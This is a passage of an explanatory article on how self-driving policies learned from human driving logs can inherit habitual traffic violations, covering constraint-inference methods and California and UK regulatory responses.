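if the path obeys the set of constraints C, and zero otherwise. R measures how attractive the path would be without any constraints, for example because it is quick. Z_C is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that C allows. A constraint that rules out only paths nobody took makes Z_C smaller, so every recorded path becomes more probable. The method looks for the constraints that raise this probability the most.

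Suppose drivers who cared only about speed would cross a junction at 25 mph 90% of the time, roll through at 5 mph 9% of the time and stop 1% of the time. In 100 recordings, 80 drivers roll through, 20 stop and nobody crosses at 25 mph. A constraint against crossing at 25 mph makes each recording ten times as probable, so the method infers it with great confidence. A constraint requiring a full stop would make the 80 recordings of rolling drivers impossible, so the method rejects it.

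Researchers can allow for a few drivers who ignore a constraint. With an allowance of 5%, the method would infer the stop rule from 99 full stops and one roll, but it would still reject the rule in the 80/20 example. The method learns the rules that people follow, which here amount to "slow down at the junction". It can also infer rules that don't exist. If no car in the logs met a parked truck, the method might infer that drivers must never cross the center line.

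### Telling an exception from a habit

Both methods rely on how often people do something, and that has little to do with whether they had a good reason:

| | Good reason | No good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Crossing the center line to pass a parked truck | Rolling through an empty junction |
| Rare | Swerving over a solid line to avoid a crash | Running a red light to save time |

A policy that copies common violations and drops rare ones handles the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table correctly, but it wrongly keeps the rolling stop and drops the swerve. Studying each situation separately doesn't fix this. People cross the center line mostly when something is in the way, and they roll through stops mostly when the junction is empty. Both habits seem to suit the circumstances, and a log could show 80% of drivers doing each in those circumstances.

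The two cases differ in how much the driver would have lost by obeying the rule. A developer can estimate this by simulating the best lawful path from the same starting point. At the empty junction, obeying the rule delays the driver by about two seconds. Behind the parked truck, a driver who obeys the rule may have to wait until the truck's driver comes back.

Keeping up with speeding traffic is harder to classify. Driving ten miles at 65 mph instead of 72 takes about 54 seconds longer, and saving that time is a poor excuse for breaking the law. The excuse would be much better if driving more slowly than everyone else also made a crash more likely. Finding out whether it does requires evidence about crash risk, which a count of how many people speed doesn't provide.

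### Who answers for the offense

Until mid-2026, California police had no established way to cite a car without a driver. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called this a "gap" in how moving violations were handled, according to the Miami Herald. With a supervised system such as Tesla's FSD, the person in the driver's seat remains responsible.

The new procedure took effect on July 1. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who observes an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car endangered others. The DMV then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must fix. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to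 The Washington Times (2026).

The restrictions can cover fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's vehicles from state freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

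This approach suits inherited violations better than traffic tickets would, because a manufacturer can correct every car that runs a policy by fixing the policy. But an officer has to see the violation first, and cars are most likely to inherit rolling stops at junctions where nobody is around. Manufacturers must also report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking to the DMV, but a smooth rolling stop involves none of these.

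Since 2022, the Highway Code in Great Britain has stated that users are not responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives while it is driving itself in a valid situation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a driver. A regulated company must then make sure the vehicle continues to meet that test.

The Act also requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The draft in *Automated vehicles*, published for consultation in June 2026, treats this as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some workshop participants thought that half of all drivers already met the standard, while others thought it should mean the top 5%. Under either reading,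 a policy that faithfully copies a cross-section of drivers could fall short.

The draft's first principle is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, with no exceptions listed for obstacles or the flow of traffic. The government must have "particular regard" to the principles when it authorizes a vehicle, which leaves some room for judgment. The government also plans to assess how vehicles behave instead of setting a numerical target for crashes, so a car that habitually broke the speed limit could fail even if it never crashed.

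Under the tenth principle, any human driving data that a safety case relies on should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". The draft doesn't specify whether this applies to the logs a developer trains on, as well as those it uses to show that the car is safe. If training logs are covered, a developer would have to check how often the drivers in them broke the rules, and either filter out the violations or find more law-abiding drivers to copy.
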